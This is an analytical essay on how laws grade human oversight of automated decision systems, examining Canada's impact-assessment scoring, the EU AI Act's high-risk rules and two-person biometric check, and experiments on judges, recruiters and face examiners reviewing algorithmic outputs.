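The department that wants the system also fills out the questionnaire. It knows its own software and clients best, and it must publish the results, so outsiders can look for mistakes. There are some in this case. The department said the model was not difficult to interpret, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations when required. The combined vote of hundreds of decision trees is usually hard to follow, even though a single tree is easy. The department also reported that the system connected to other IT systems, which counted four points against it, and that the information stayed in a closed system with no connections to other systems, which counted one point in its favor.

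The reported accuracy also needs checking. According to the two forms, the model identifies "no change" files with 90% accuracy, and only about 10% of the older claims would change. If the first figure means that 90% of the "no change" predictions are correct, the department could have done just as well by closing files at random. If it means that the model finds 90% of the files that would not change, the model may be much more useful. A statistician would have asked which meaning was intended, but the department did not have to consult one at Level I.

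Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at levels II to IV must undergo peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its project at Level I avoids the reviewers who might notice the error. The instructions add to this weakness in the procedure by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not found out whether its errors are reversible thus gets the same score as one that has confirmed that they are. Giving unknown answers the highest score would give departments a reason to find out. The secretariat could also have another department repeat a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

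Departments already review each other's work at higher levels. The immigration department's (IRCC's) *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes the foreign ministry's review of a tool that IRCC uses for work permits. The tool can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers check whether the applicant may enter Canada and make every final decision. An applicant whom the tool does not find eligible goes through the ordinary procedure, which limits the harm to applicants from a wrong output.

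Self-assessment also depends on departments recognizing which systems need an assessment. By November 2025 the government had published a first version of a register of its AI systems, compiled from sources including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Comparing the register with the published assessments could reveal projects for which departments skipped the questionnaire, although they do not need to complete it for AI systems that neither make nor support decisions about clients.

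The score can also become outdated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment after significant modifications. These should include a supplier replacing one model with another. The advocacy group AIGS Canada, in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asks for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, comparable to the safeguards in nuclear power and aviation. These requirements would be excessive for a system handling a backlog of small benefit corrections, but they are reasonable for a Level IV system whose decisions nobody can reverse.

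### Adding up unlike harms

In the employment insurance assessment, connecting to other IT systems added four points, and the combined effects on claimants' rights, dignity, health and income also added four. Both belong in a risk assessment, but they may need different remedies. A data connection may need better security, while a threat to someone's health may need a doctor to make the decision. Because the points are added into one total, nobody can tell from the resulting level which problem produced it.

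Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. In the current tool, the worst possible answers to every question about the decision and its impact give 8 + 52 = 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. That would put a project at Level II, where no human has to decide, unless it scored about 25 more points in the other four groups. A real project would score some of these, since it would probably use personal information. But a simple, well-documented program that made irreversible decisions from a single database might not score enough to reach Level III. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, but the scoring does not guarantee that decisions with such effects reach even Level III.

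A minimum level would correct this. If a department answered that a decision could have very high or irreversible effects on someone's rights or health, the project could be assigned at least Level III, whatever its total score. The score would still be useful for setting the amount of training and peer review, where an error of a few points does less harm.

### When safeguards lower the required control

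Suppose a project has a raw score of 99, which is 58.6% of the maximum and therefore Level III. With 61 mitigation points out of 77, or 79.2%, it stays there. With 62 points, or 80.5%, the deduction applies:

*final score = 99 × 0.85 = 84.15, or 49.8% of 169*

One more mitigation point lowers the project to Level II, so a human no longer has to make the final decision.

The deduction gives departments a reason to consult experts and test their data, and a well-run system may need less human control than a carelessly run one. But many of the measures do not prevent a wrong decision. In the employment insurance assessment, 8 of the 29 mitigation points came from features of the audit trail. A good audit trail helps an investigator find out what went wrong, but only after the claimant has lost the money.

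That assessment also earned two points because staff could override the system and one because the system logged the overrides. A project near the threshold could therefore avoid the requirement that a human make the decision merely because staff can override the system. Measures that reduce errors before a decision takes effect would better justify looser control, and the department should have to show that they work. A simpler solution would be to let the deduction relax only the requirements for peer review and approval.

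### Two simpler rules

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a grid with only two ratings. One is the influence of the system's output compared with other evidence, and the other is the consequence of a wrong decision. The combined risk determines the control:

- High risk requires a *human in command*, who has the final say and also decides when and how to use the system.
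- Medium to medium-high risk requires a human in the loop.
- Low to medium risk requires a human on the loop.

A bank's loan model has high influence and high consequences, so a loan officer makes the final decision. A program that predicts which students may drop out has high influence and medium consequences, so a teacher or counsellor reviews each prediction. Appointment scheduling in a clinic has medium influence and low consequences, so staff only monitor it.

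A manager could fill in this grid in ten minutes. A high consequence always means at least medium risk, so harmless data cannot offset it. But the categories overlap. The employment insurance model has high influence, because the department closes files based on its prediction, and low consequences for most claimants. It is therefore a medium risk, which could mean either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić also assign credit a human in the loop in their general discussion but a human in command in their worked case. They call for human confirmation or command in collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles too, although a driver would rarely have time to provide it.

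An even simpler rule would use only the Canadian form's question about whether a decision requires judgement or discretion, and let software decide alone only if it does not. Italy's highest administrative court came close to this position in its first ruling on the teachers' postings. A legislature can apply the rule by reading the statute, without examining the software. The rule also keeps a person in charge where the law requires a personal assessment, such as whether a marriage is genuine.

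However, a decision without discretion can still do great harm. An official may have to end someone's only income after a missed deadline, and a program may have recorded the wrong date. Employment insurance shows a second gap. Recalculating a benefit follows fixed rules, and the department answered that no discretion was involved. But the random forest predicts the result from other claims instead of applying those rules. The rule would therefore also need a how-property that requires the program to carry out the legal calculation itself.

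### Separating failure from harm

In 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The fault was serious, but the loss also depended on how long the software could keep trading. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate these two factors in a formula:

*E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]*

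Here *P(F)* is the probability that the system fails in a given decision, *P(H | F, A)* is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level *A*, and *E[S | H]* is the average loss when harm occurs. Better software reduces *P(F)*, while human control mainly reduces *P(H | F, A)*.

In their invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures take effect. With review of larger loans, 15% do:

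- Little review: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application
- More review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per application

The review saves $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000. It would pay for itself even if it stopped only two more of the 30 monthly failures, so in this example the reviewers do not have to be very good. If each harmful failure cost $3,000 instead, all 30 would cost $90,000, which is less than the review costs, so even a perfect review would not be worth it financially.

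Multiplying these factors avoids part of the problem with the Canadian score. If the possible loss becomes ten times as large, so does the expected loss, but a worse answer on the questionnaire adds only a few points. The second factor can also be measured. The employment department could plant underpayments to test its spot checks, much as a passenger unit could use test bookings, and the result would be more informative than the questionnaire's two points for having an override.

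The formula's assumptions are often false. It counts harm only when the software fails, but a reviewer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. It also treats the failure rate as independent of the level of automation, although a firm that trusts its software may test it less. Srivastava and Sah assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures, and they leave empirical testing to future work.

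Someone using the formula must also put a dollar value on the harm and decide whose losses count. In the earlier employment insurance form, the department estimated that claimants whose files it wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. The claimant bears that loss but the department pays for the review, so a department that counted only its own costs would never find it worthwhile to review underpaid claims.

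## The EU AI Act: oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context

The EU's AI Act, which covers companies as well as public authorities, sorts systems through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Canada's questionnaire instead adds up points, so several harmless answers can offset an alarming one. Systems the Act classes as "high-risk" must have human oversight, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act's questions are fairly precise, but companies, standards bodies and courts must decide most of what its oversight rule requires.

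Suppose one program ranks 300 job applicants for a large retailer, and another compares faces in recorded footage of a robbery with a police photo database. The Act classifies both as high-risk but does not treat them the same way.

### Banned uses and high-risk uses

The Act bans some uses even when a human oversees the system. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and live facial recognition by the police in public places. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers software that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

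The retailer may use software to rank applicants, but not to infer their emotions from their faces in a video interview. The ban on live facial recognition has exceptions, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. The robbery search does not need an exception, because the police are using recorded footage.

A system that passes this test can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a surgical robot, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or the safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may appear on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count, so a system does not become high-risk merely because a police force or an employer uses it.

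The ranking program is on the list because it evaluates job candidates. The police program performs remote biometric identification, meaning it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from this category software that follows a red scarf through a crowd, because a scarf is not biometric data. They also exclude an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport, unless the gate also searches a criminal database.

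A system's risk class depends on the purpose that its provider describes in its manuals and advertising. Anyone can therefore classify a system before it goes into use, whereas a credit agency may not know whether its score counts as a decision until it learns what the bank does with it. However, providers may understate what their products are for. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude recruitment if its advertising promotes that use. The draft would also treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost everything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Read literally, this would cover many general chatbots. If a chatbot's provider has clearly excluded recruitment and a retailer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the provider's duties can pass to the retailer.

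### The exception for minor roles

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list of uses if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for example by pointing out contradictions in a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
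- It prepares an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

The exception is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. A program that converts visa documents into text and files them in fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful". The ranking program cannot qualify, because it evaluates each applicant. A vendor cannot avoid this by selling it as several modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together, as with court software.

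Adding a person does not lower a system's risk class either. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers not to assume that a human in the loop will change the outcome. Under the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the program's own task is minor, for example because a recruiter had finished the assessment before the program checked it. This is sensible because the duty of oversight follows from the high-risk class, so if promising oversight could remove a system from that class, it would also remove the duty. Canada's scoring has this flaw, because points for an override can help a department avoid the rule that a human must decide.

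The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A system profiles people if it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The ranking program does this to every applicant. A program that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions would also lose the exception if it evaluated the recruiters who made them.

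Face matching may not be profiling, since identifying somebody does not by itself predict or judge anything about them. But the police program would probably fail the four conditions anyway, because officers use the match to decide whom to investigate.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, so they face the same temptation as a Canadian department that fills in its own questionnaire. They must document their reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database, and they can be fined if they misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, shortened the database entry. Providers must still name the condition they rely on but no longer have to summarise why it applies. This saves them very little work, since they must still write the full assessment,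 and it makes doubtful exemptions harder for journalists and rejected applicants to spot.

### What overseers must be able to do

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The table lists the five abilities overseers need, with invented examples for the two programs.

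| Ability | Ranking applicants | Matching faces |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that the developer never tested it on people returning from a career break | Know that it is unreliable on dark or blurred images |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that first place is only a prediction | Remember that it may offer a lookalike when the robber is not in the database |
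| Interpret the output correctly | See which parts of a CV lowered the score | Know that a similarity score of 0.9 is not a 90% probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview the applicant in 240th place | Reject a match despite a high score |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt the automatic rejection emails | Halt a search that is using the wrong image |

Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the list is adjustable. The Commission acknowledges on its overview page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, and gives hiring as an example. Article 14 requires correct interpretation of the system's output given the available tools, but not a full explanation. A neural network that nobody can explain could therefore still rank the retailer's applicants, whereas Italian administrative judges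 might have rejected such a network for assigning teachers.

The provider builds in the oversight measures it can, such as a button that displays the lowest-ranked applications, and specifies others that the deployer should take. According to Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider should also include, where appropriate, operational limits that the system cannot override.

Article 26 requires the retailer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The German engineering association VDE lists further tasks, including following the instructions for use, checking that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending the system when risks or malfunctions arise. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using the system.

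This division follows what each party can control, but it leaves a weak point between them. The vendor does not know whether the retailer will give its recruiter two days or ten minutes for the 300 applications. The retailer knows, but cannot redesign a screen that hides everyone below 20th place. If the recruiter misses a strong applicant, the vendor and the retailer can each plausibly blame the other. The vendor could reduce the problem by stating in the instructions how many applications one person can properly check in an hour. A retailer that allowed only a tenth of the time needed would then find it hard to claim that it had followed the instructions.

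The July amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Previously, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the retailer's overseer to be competent, but the colleagues who act on the ranking may know much less about it.

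### Two people for one face

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification: the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a double gate, while the rest of the article mostly requires switches.

The reason is that a wrong match can do harm, and wrong matches are likely when a database is large. Suppose the police compare a robber's face with a million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000. It would return about ten wrong candidates even if the robber were not in the database. They would all resemble the robber, so a person would also find them hard to reject.

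A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same false match in 1% of cases (10% × 10%). If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure remains 10%. In practice it would probably lie in between, because both reviewers see the same lookalike.

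In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software had linked a blurred image from a shop's camera to his driving licence photo. The person who picked him out of a photo line-up had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the camera footage. This confirmation added almost nothing because it relied on the same poor image.

The recital's requirements for the two checks are easy to meet. Both reviewers can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Two officers at neighbouring desks could comply by each clicking to confirm the match. "Separately" should at least mean that the second officer does not see the first one's answer. Ideally, one of them would also look for evidence other than the face, such as where the suspect's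 phone was at the time of the offence.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. If a national law did this for law enforcement, a single officer could verify the match in the robbery case. A football club legally allowed to look for banned fans at its gates would still need two people. A misidentified fan might miss a game, while a misidentified robbery suspect might spend the night in a cell, so the exception would loosen control where a mistake does more harm.

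The reasons for the exception support it in urgent cases, but not across whole fields of government. A border post may have only one officer on duty at night, and the search for a missing child cannot wait for a second officer. Police work also has safeguards that a football club lacks, such as judges who must approve further detention. A national law could let one officer act at once in an emergency and require a second to confirm the match within a few hours. When there is no emergency, the second officer could check the match before any arrest.

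Article 26 partly compensates for the exception. When the police use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect, they need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. Every use must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. However, they need no authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The robbery search probably counts as an initial identification, so in a country that had also dropped the two-person rule, one officer could run it, confirm the result and begin investigating the man in the photograph.

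### New dates and unfinished guidance

The bans already apply, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet. The July amendment postponed the rules for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It left the text of both articles unchanged.

If a system such as the ranking program is on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to the amendment's recitals, the date of the first copy is decisive, so the vendor could still sell new copies of the same model years later without having to comply. How often this matters will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police program, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

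A main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the first standard, on quality management, appeared that month and the others were still in development.

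The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers only logging, as CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published on 7 August and opened to comments until 7 October. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations.

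The Commission's guidelines on classification are at a similar stage. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Even the final version will not bind the courts, and it will cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission must write separate guidelines on how to comply with Article 14, and since July the Act has also provided for guidance on the deployer's duties.

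### Three factors and no method

Article 14 lists the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, but gives no method for working out how much oversight they require. The retailer could describe all three accurately: rejected applicants lose a chance of a job, the software sends the rejections by itself, and one recruiter handles 300 applications a week. The retailer still could not determine from the article whether the recruiter must read 20 of the applications, 50 or all of them.

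The factors can also conflict. Software that controls a city's water supply may have to close a valve within a second. Its high risk and autonomy seem to call for close control, but no one could approve each movement of the valve in time. "Commensurate" oversight could mean more staff, louder alarms or tighter limits set in advance. It could even mean not automating the valve.

Other schemes give more guidance. Amoroso and Tamburrini define five levels of human control for weapons and default to the strictest when in doubt. Canada's directive has faults, but an official can look up in a table whether a human must make the decision. The AI Act has neither levels nor a default. A provider that breaches its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company facing a fine that large should be able to find out in advance what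 it must do, and a rejected applicant should be able to check whether the company complied.

The July amendment to the Act added a list of codes that sorts AI systems by technique, separating rule-based systems from machine learning, generative AI and newer kinds, including agents. Authorities will use the codes to record which systems an outside assessor is competent to examine. Article 14 does not use them, so opacity and self-learning affect the required oversight only if someone counts them as part of the risk.

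The argument for open wording is that Article 14 has to cover very different systems, including those used for marking exams, assessing asylum applications, dispatching ambulances and performing surgery. Requiring a person to approve every output would suit asylum applications but could fatally delay an ambulance. Legislators also needed more than three years to agree on the Act, whereas a standards body can revise a technical standard without reopening the law. These are good reasons to keep fixed levels of oversight out of the article, but companies still need a method for setting those levels, and for now they have only drafts and interim advice.

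### From factors to measures

Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid is one way to fill the gap. It would put a human in charge of both example programs, because both strongly influence the decision and their mistakes can be serious. That is reasonable, but the grid doesn't distinguish between them. The police need to know whether one match is correct, while the retailer needs to know who was overlooked in the ranking.

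DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the draft standard prEN 18229-3. Judging by its table of contents, it takes a more useful approach, starting with risk scenarios and the time available to react before turning to the choice of measures. It lists three categories of measure: reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover overloaded overseers and cases in which no person can intervene in real time.

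If the final standard keeps this order, it could supply much of the missing method. The water valve must react faster than a person can, so its operator would need automatic limits and an alarm for anything unusual. The retailer can wait two days before sending rejections, so a recruiter can review a sample first. The police have time to check a match before they act on it, and the draft has clauses for them on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and keeping reviewers independent of each other. These clauses could remedy the weakness of letting two people at neighbouring desks confirm a match with a click each.

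Reaction time determines which kind of oversight is possible, but not how much is enough. To judge that, it would help to know whether the affected person can undo the mistake and whether the overseer has any evidence besides the program's output. A rejected applicant rarely gets the same job later, and the recruiter can check the output against the full CV, so reading more CVs is worthwhile. If the overseer has nothing to compare the output with, extra time does little good, and the provider should improve the system or restrict its use.

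Another approach is to test whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses tests that range from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist could confirm that the retailer's software has an override button and that the recruiter has attended a course. An empirical test could add ten strong applications that the software is known to rank too low, and count how many the recruiter finds in an ordinary week. The checklist takes an hour, but a company could pass it even if its oversight never catches a mistake.

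With an empirical test, a regulator could require the recruiter to find, say, seven of the ten and let the retailer decide how, instead of calculating the right amount of oversight from the three factors. The pass mark would still be a judgement about acceptable risk, but people could see and criticise it. However, results depend on the staff and their workload. A vendor might test its software with rested specialists and sell it to an employer whose only recruiter also runs the payroll. Small companies could not each afford a full study, but the vendor could run one and publish the conditions, and every deployer could repeat a small version with a few planted cases.

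The Act could also borrow the default from the weapons framework. A person would have to approve every decision that harms someone until the provider shows by testing that looser oversight catches enough errors. The Act's wording would stay flexible, but providers would have a reason to test. This default would need an exception for valves and ambulances, where waiting for approval is dangerous.

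### A working switch or a nominal gate

A company may respond to Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign every automated decision. As Baum and Laux argue, a working switch of the kind that Article 14 requires may protect people better than such a nominal gate. Suppose the software puts 280 of the retailer's 300 applicants out of the running, among them ten strong applicants whom it has misjudged. A manager who spends ten seconds confirming each rejection needs 47 minutes and reads no CVs. In about the same time, a recruiter could read 15 of the rejected applications for three minutes each. If the recruiter picks them at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one of the ten is:

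*1 − (265/280 × 264/279 × … × 256/271) ≈ 43%*

The recruiter might then recognise the mistake, stop the rejections and look for the cause, which could help all ten, while the manager's signatures help none of them. With these invented figures, the switch is the better use of 47 minutes.

But the sample misses all ten more often than not. An applicant whose application the recruiter never reads gets no individual attention, however well the retailer oversees its software in general. Article 14 works well for errors that follow a pattern, such as a model that marks down everyone with a career break. It does much less for a single applicant whose degree certificate the software misread, because that mistake won't show up in any statistic and a random sample probably won't include it.

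The two laws also give applicants different rights. Where Article 22 applies, a rejected applicant can go to court if the retailer decided by software alone without a valid exception. Under two of the exceptions, the applicant can demand that a person look at the case. Article 14 gives applicants neither right. It sets requirements for the system, which market surveillance authorities enforce. An applicant can complain to the authority and, under another article of the Act, ask the retailer to explain what role the software played in the decision, but cannot demand a new decision from a person.

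The argument is less important because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so companies can't choose between the two laws. A retailer may monitor its ranking program well and still be making automated decisions about the 280 people nobody looked at. Having a manager sign every rejection may also fall short of effective oversight under Article 14. The sensible arrangement for this program would be to hold the rejection emails for two days while a recruiter checks a sample, and afterwards to have a person read the full application of anyone who objects.

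## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

In the retailer example, a recruiter who read a misjudged application might recognise the mistake. Every graded rule relies on a similar assumption, because closer human control is worthwhile only if the person catches the program's errors and adds few of their own. Researchers have tested whether judges, recruiters, bank staff and people who compare faces do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

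### Judges with and without a risk score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in its criminal court. The tool uses a person's age and criminal record to rate how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation on bail. The judicial officer received the ratings and the recommendation in a random half of first hearings, and decided without them in the rest.

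*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officers moved modestly towards the advice. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, officers let 45% go without a cash deposit when they had the tool and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the group with the tool went on to commit a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

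Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and the threat of losing a deposit seems to have influenced only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect judge with a perfect risk score could have prevented little crime by choosing who had to pay a deposit.

James Greiner, a member of the team, also worked with the statistician Kosuke Imai and others to test whether the tool made the decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody learns what a jailed person would have done if released. But because the hearings were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, the researchers could still calculate the difference in error rates between the two groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of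 the trial. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the judge's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

On its own, the tool would have done worse than the judge. It recommended a deposit in about 37% of cases, while the judge, deciding without the tool, required a deposit in 25%, and many of the extra deposits would have been unnecessary. For missed court dates, the judge is better if one unnecessary deposit is at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The language model Llama 3 was also too harsh, but newer models surpassed it long ago, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

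The form of the advice also affects decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a decision, presumably because a judge who followed the program is harder to blame. Replacing a score (court level 0) with a recommendation (level 1) may therefore influence judges even if they have no duty to justify departing from it.

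*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a recommendation can change many borderline decisions without changing the overall figures much.

### When judges overrule the program

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a program, whereas the Dane County trial tested whether a program helps judges. The paper covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges overrode the program in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

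The court assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, though this was not a randomised trial, and some judges released many more people than others. The most lenient judges' cases show how nearly all defendants with a given score behave when they are free. From this the researchers estimated how much misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) there would have been if the program had decided, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. The law in that city requires bail judges to consider only such misconduct, so it is a fair standard for their overrides.

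Overriding the program raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When judges overrode the program, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by tossing a coin.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, but the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, none of which the program used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also began to detain more low-risk people after another defendant allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

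These figures depend on the estimates for people who stayed in jail. Ignoring the random assignment and assuming the best or the worst about every detained person would have put the share of judges who did worse anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of making the estimates gave results similar to the reported figures, which makes the finding fairly credible for this city.

The result from Angelova and colleagues seems to contradict the one from Dane County, where the judge would have done better than the tool. This may be partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, so they tested only whether the program picked the right people. In Dane County the tool was also stricter than the judge, and its unnecessary strictness counted as error. A program can rank people well and still have a threshold that is too harsh, so a court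 that adopts a program should choose the threshold itself.

The variation among the judges is a problem for any bridge rule, because a rule that depends only on the system's properties doesn't account for the skill of the person who checks it. All 62 judges had the same program, task and area of law, yet overriding the program helped in some courtrooms and did harm in others.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

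In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

One group decided without advice. A second got advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality. The third got advice from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

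Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that professionals were as likely to follow a biased program as a fair one. Without advice from a program, the professionals favoured women over men. The biased program reversed this preference and also made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair program reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

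The professionals rejected a great deal of the program's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They earned no more than the group without advice, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the program. They also did not reject advice selectively enough to remove the discrimination. Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but in this experiment an explicit warning about the program's own bias was not enough to prevent discrimination.

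People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment, in which 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that four of the five had equal credentials and that the researchers simulated advice with different degrees of racial bias. When the bias was severe, participants followed the advice in about 90% of cases. With four equally good candidates, they had little reason to prefer their own choice to the program's. The European professionals may have resisted more because their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and because the professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand.

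Both experiments used simplified applications, so recruiters with a full CV and an interview might do better. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

### People who check face matches

In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues tested how well people check face matches, a task that looks easier than predicting a crime because the reviewer can see both photographs. They used the software that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. For each photograph, the software produced a list of similar faces, and the participant had to decide whether the same person was among them. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were more accurate by 20 percentage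 points.

People judge less independently when they know an earlier answer. In a 2020 experiment by John Howard and colleagues, more than 300 volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces. A label giving an earlier judgment of "same person" or "different people" shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the label attributed that judgment to a computer or a human. The second reviewer under the AI Act's two-person rule is therefore a much weaker check if they know what the first one decided.

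The top-ranked face recognition programs now show very small differences between demographic groups in US government tests, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But wrongful arrests from false matches continue, and most of the known cases involve Black people.

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists at least fourteen, and Biometric Update calls Robert Dillon of Florida the fifteenth. These counts don't give a failure rate,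 because nobody publishes how many false matches officers reviewed and rejected.

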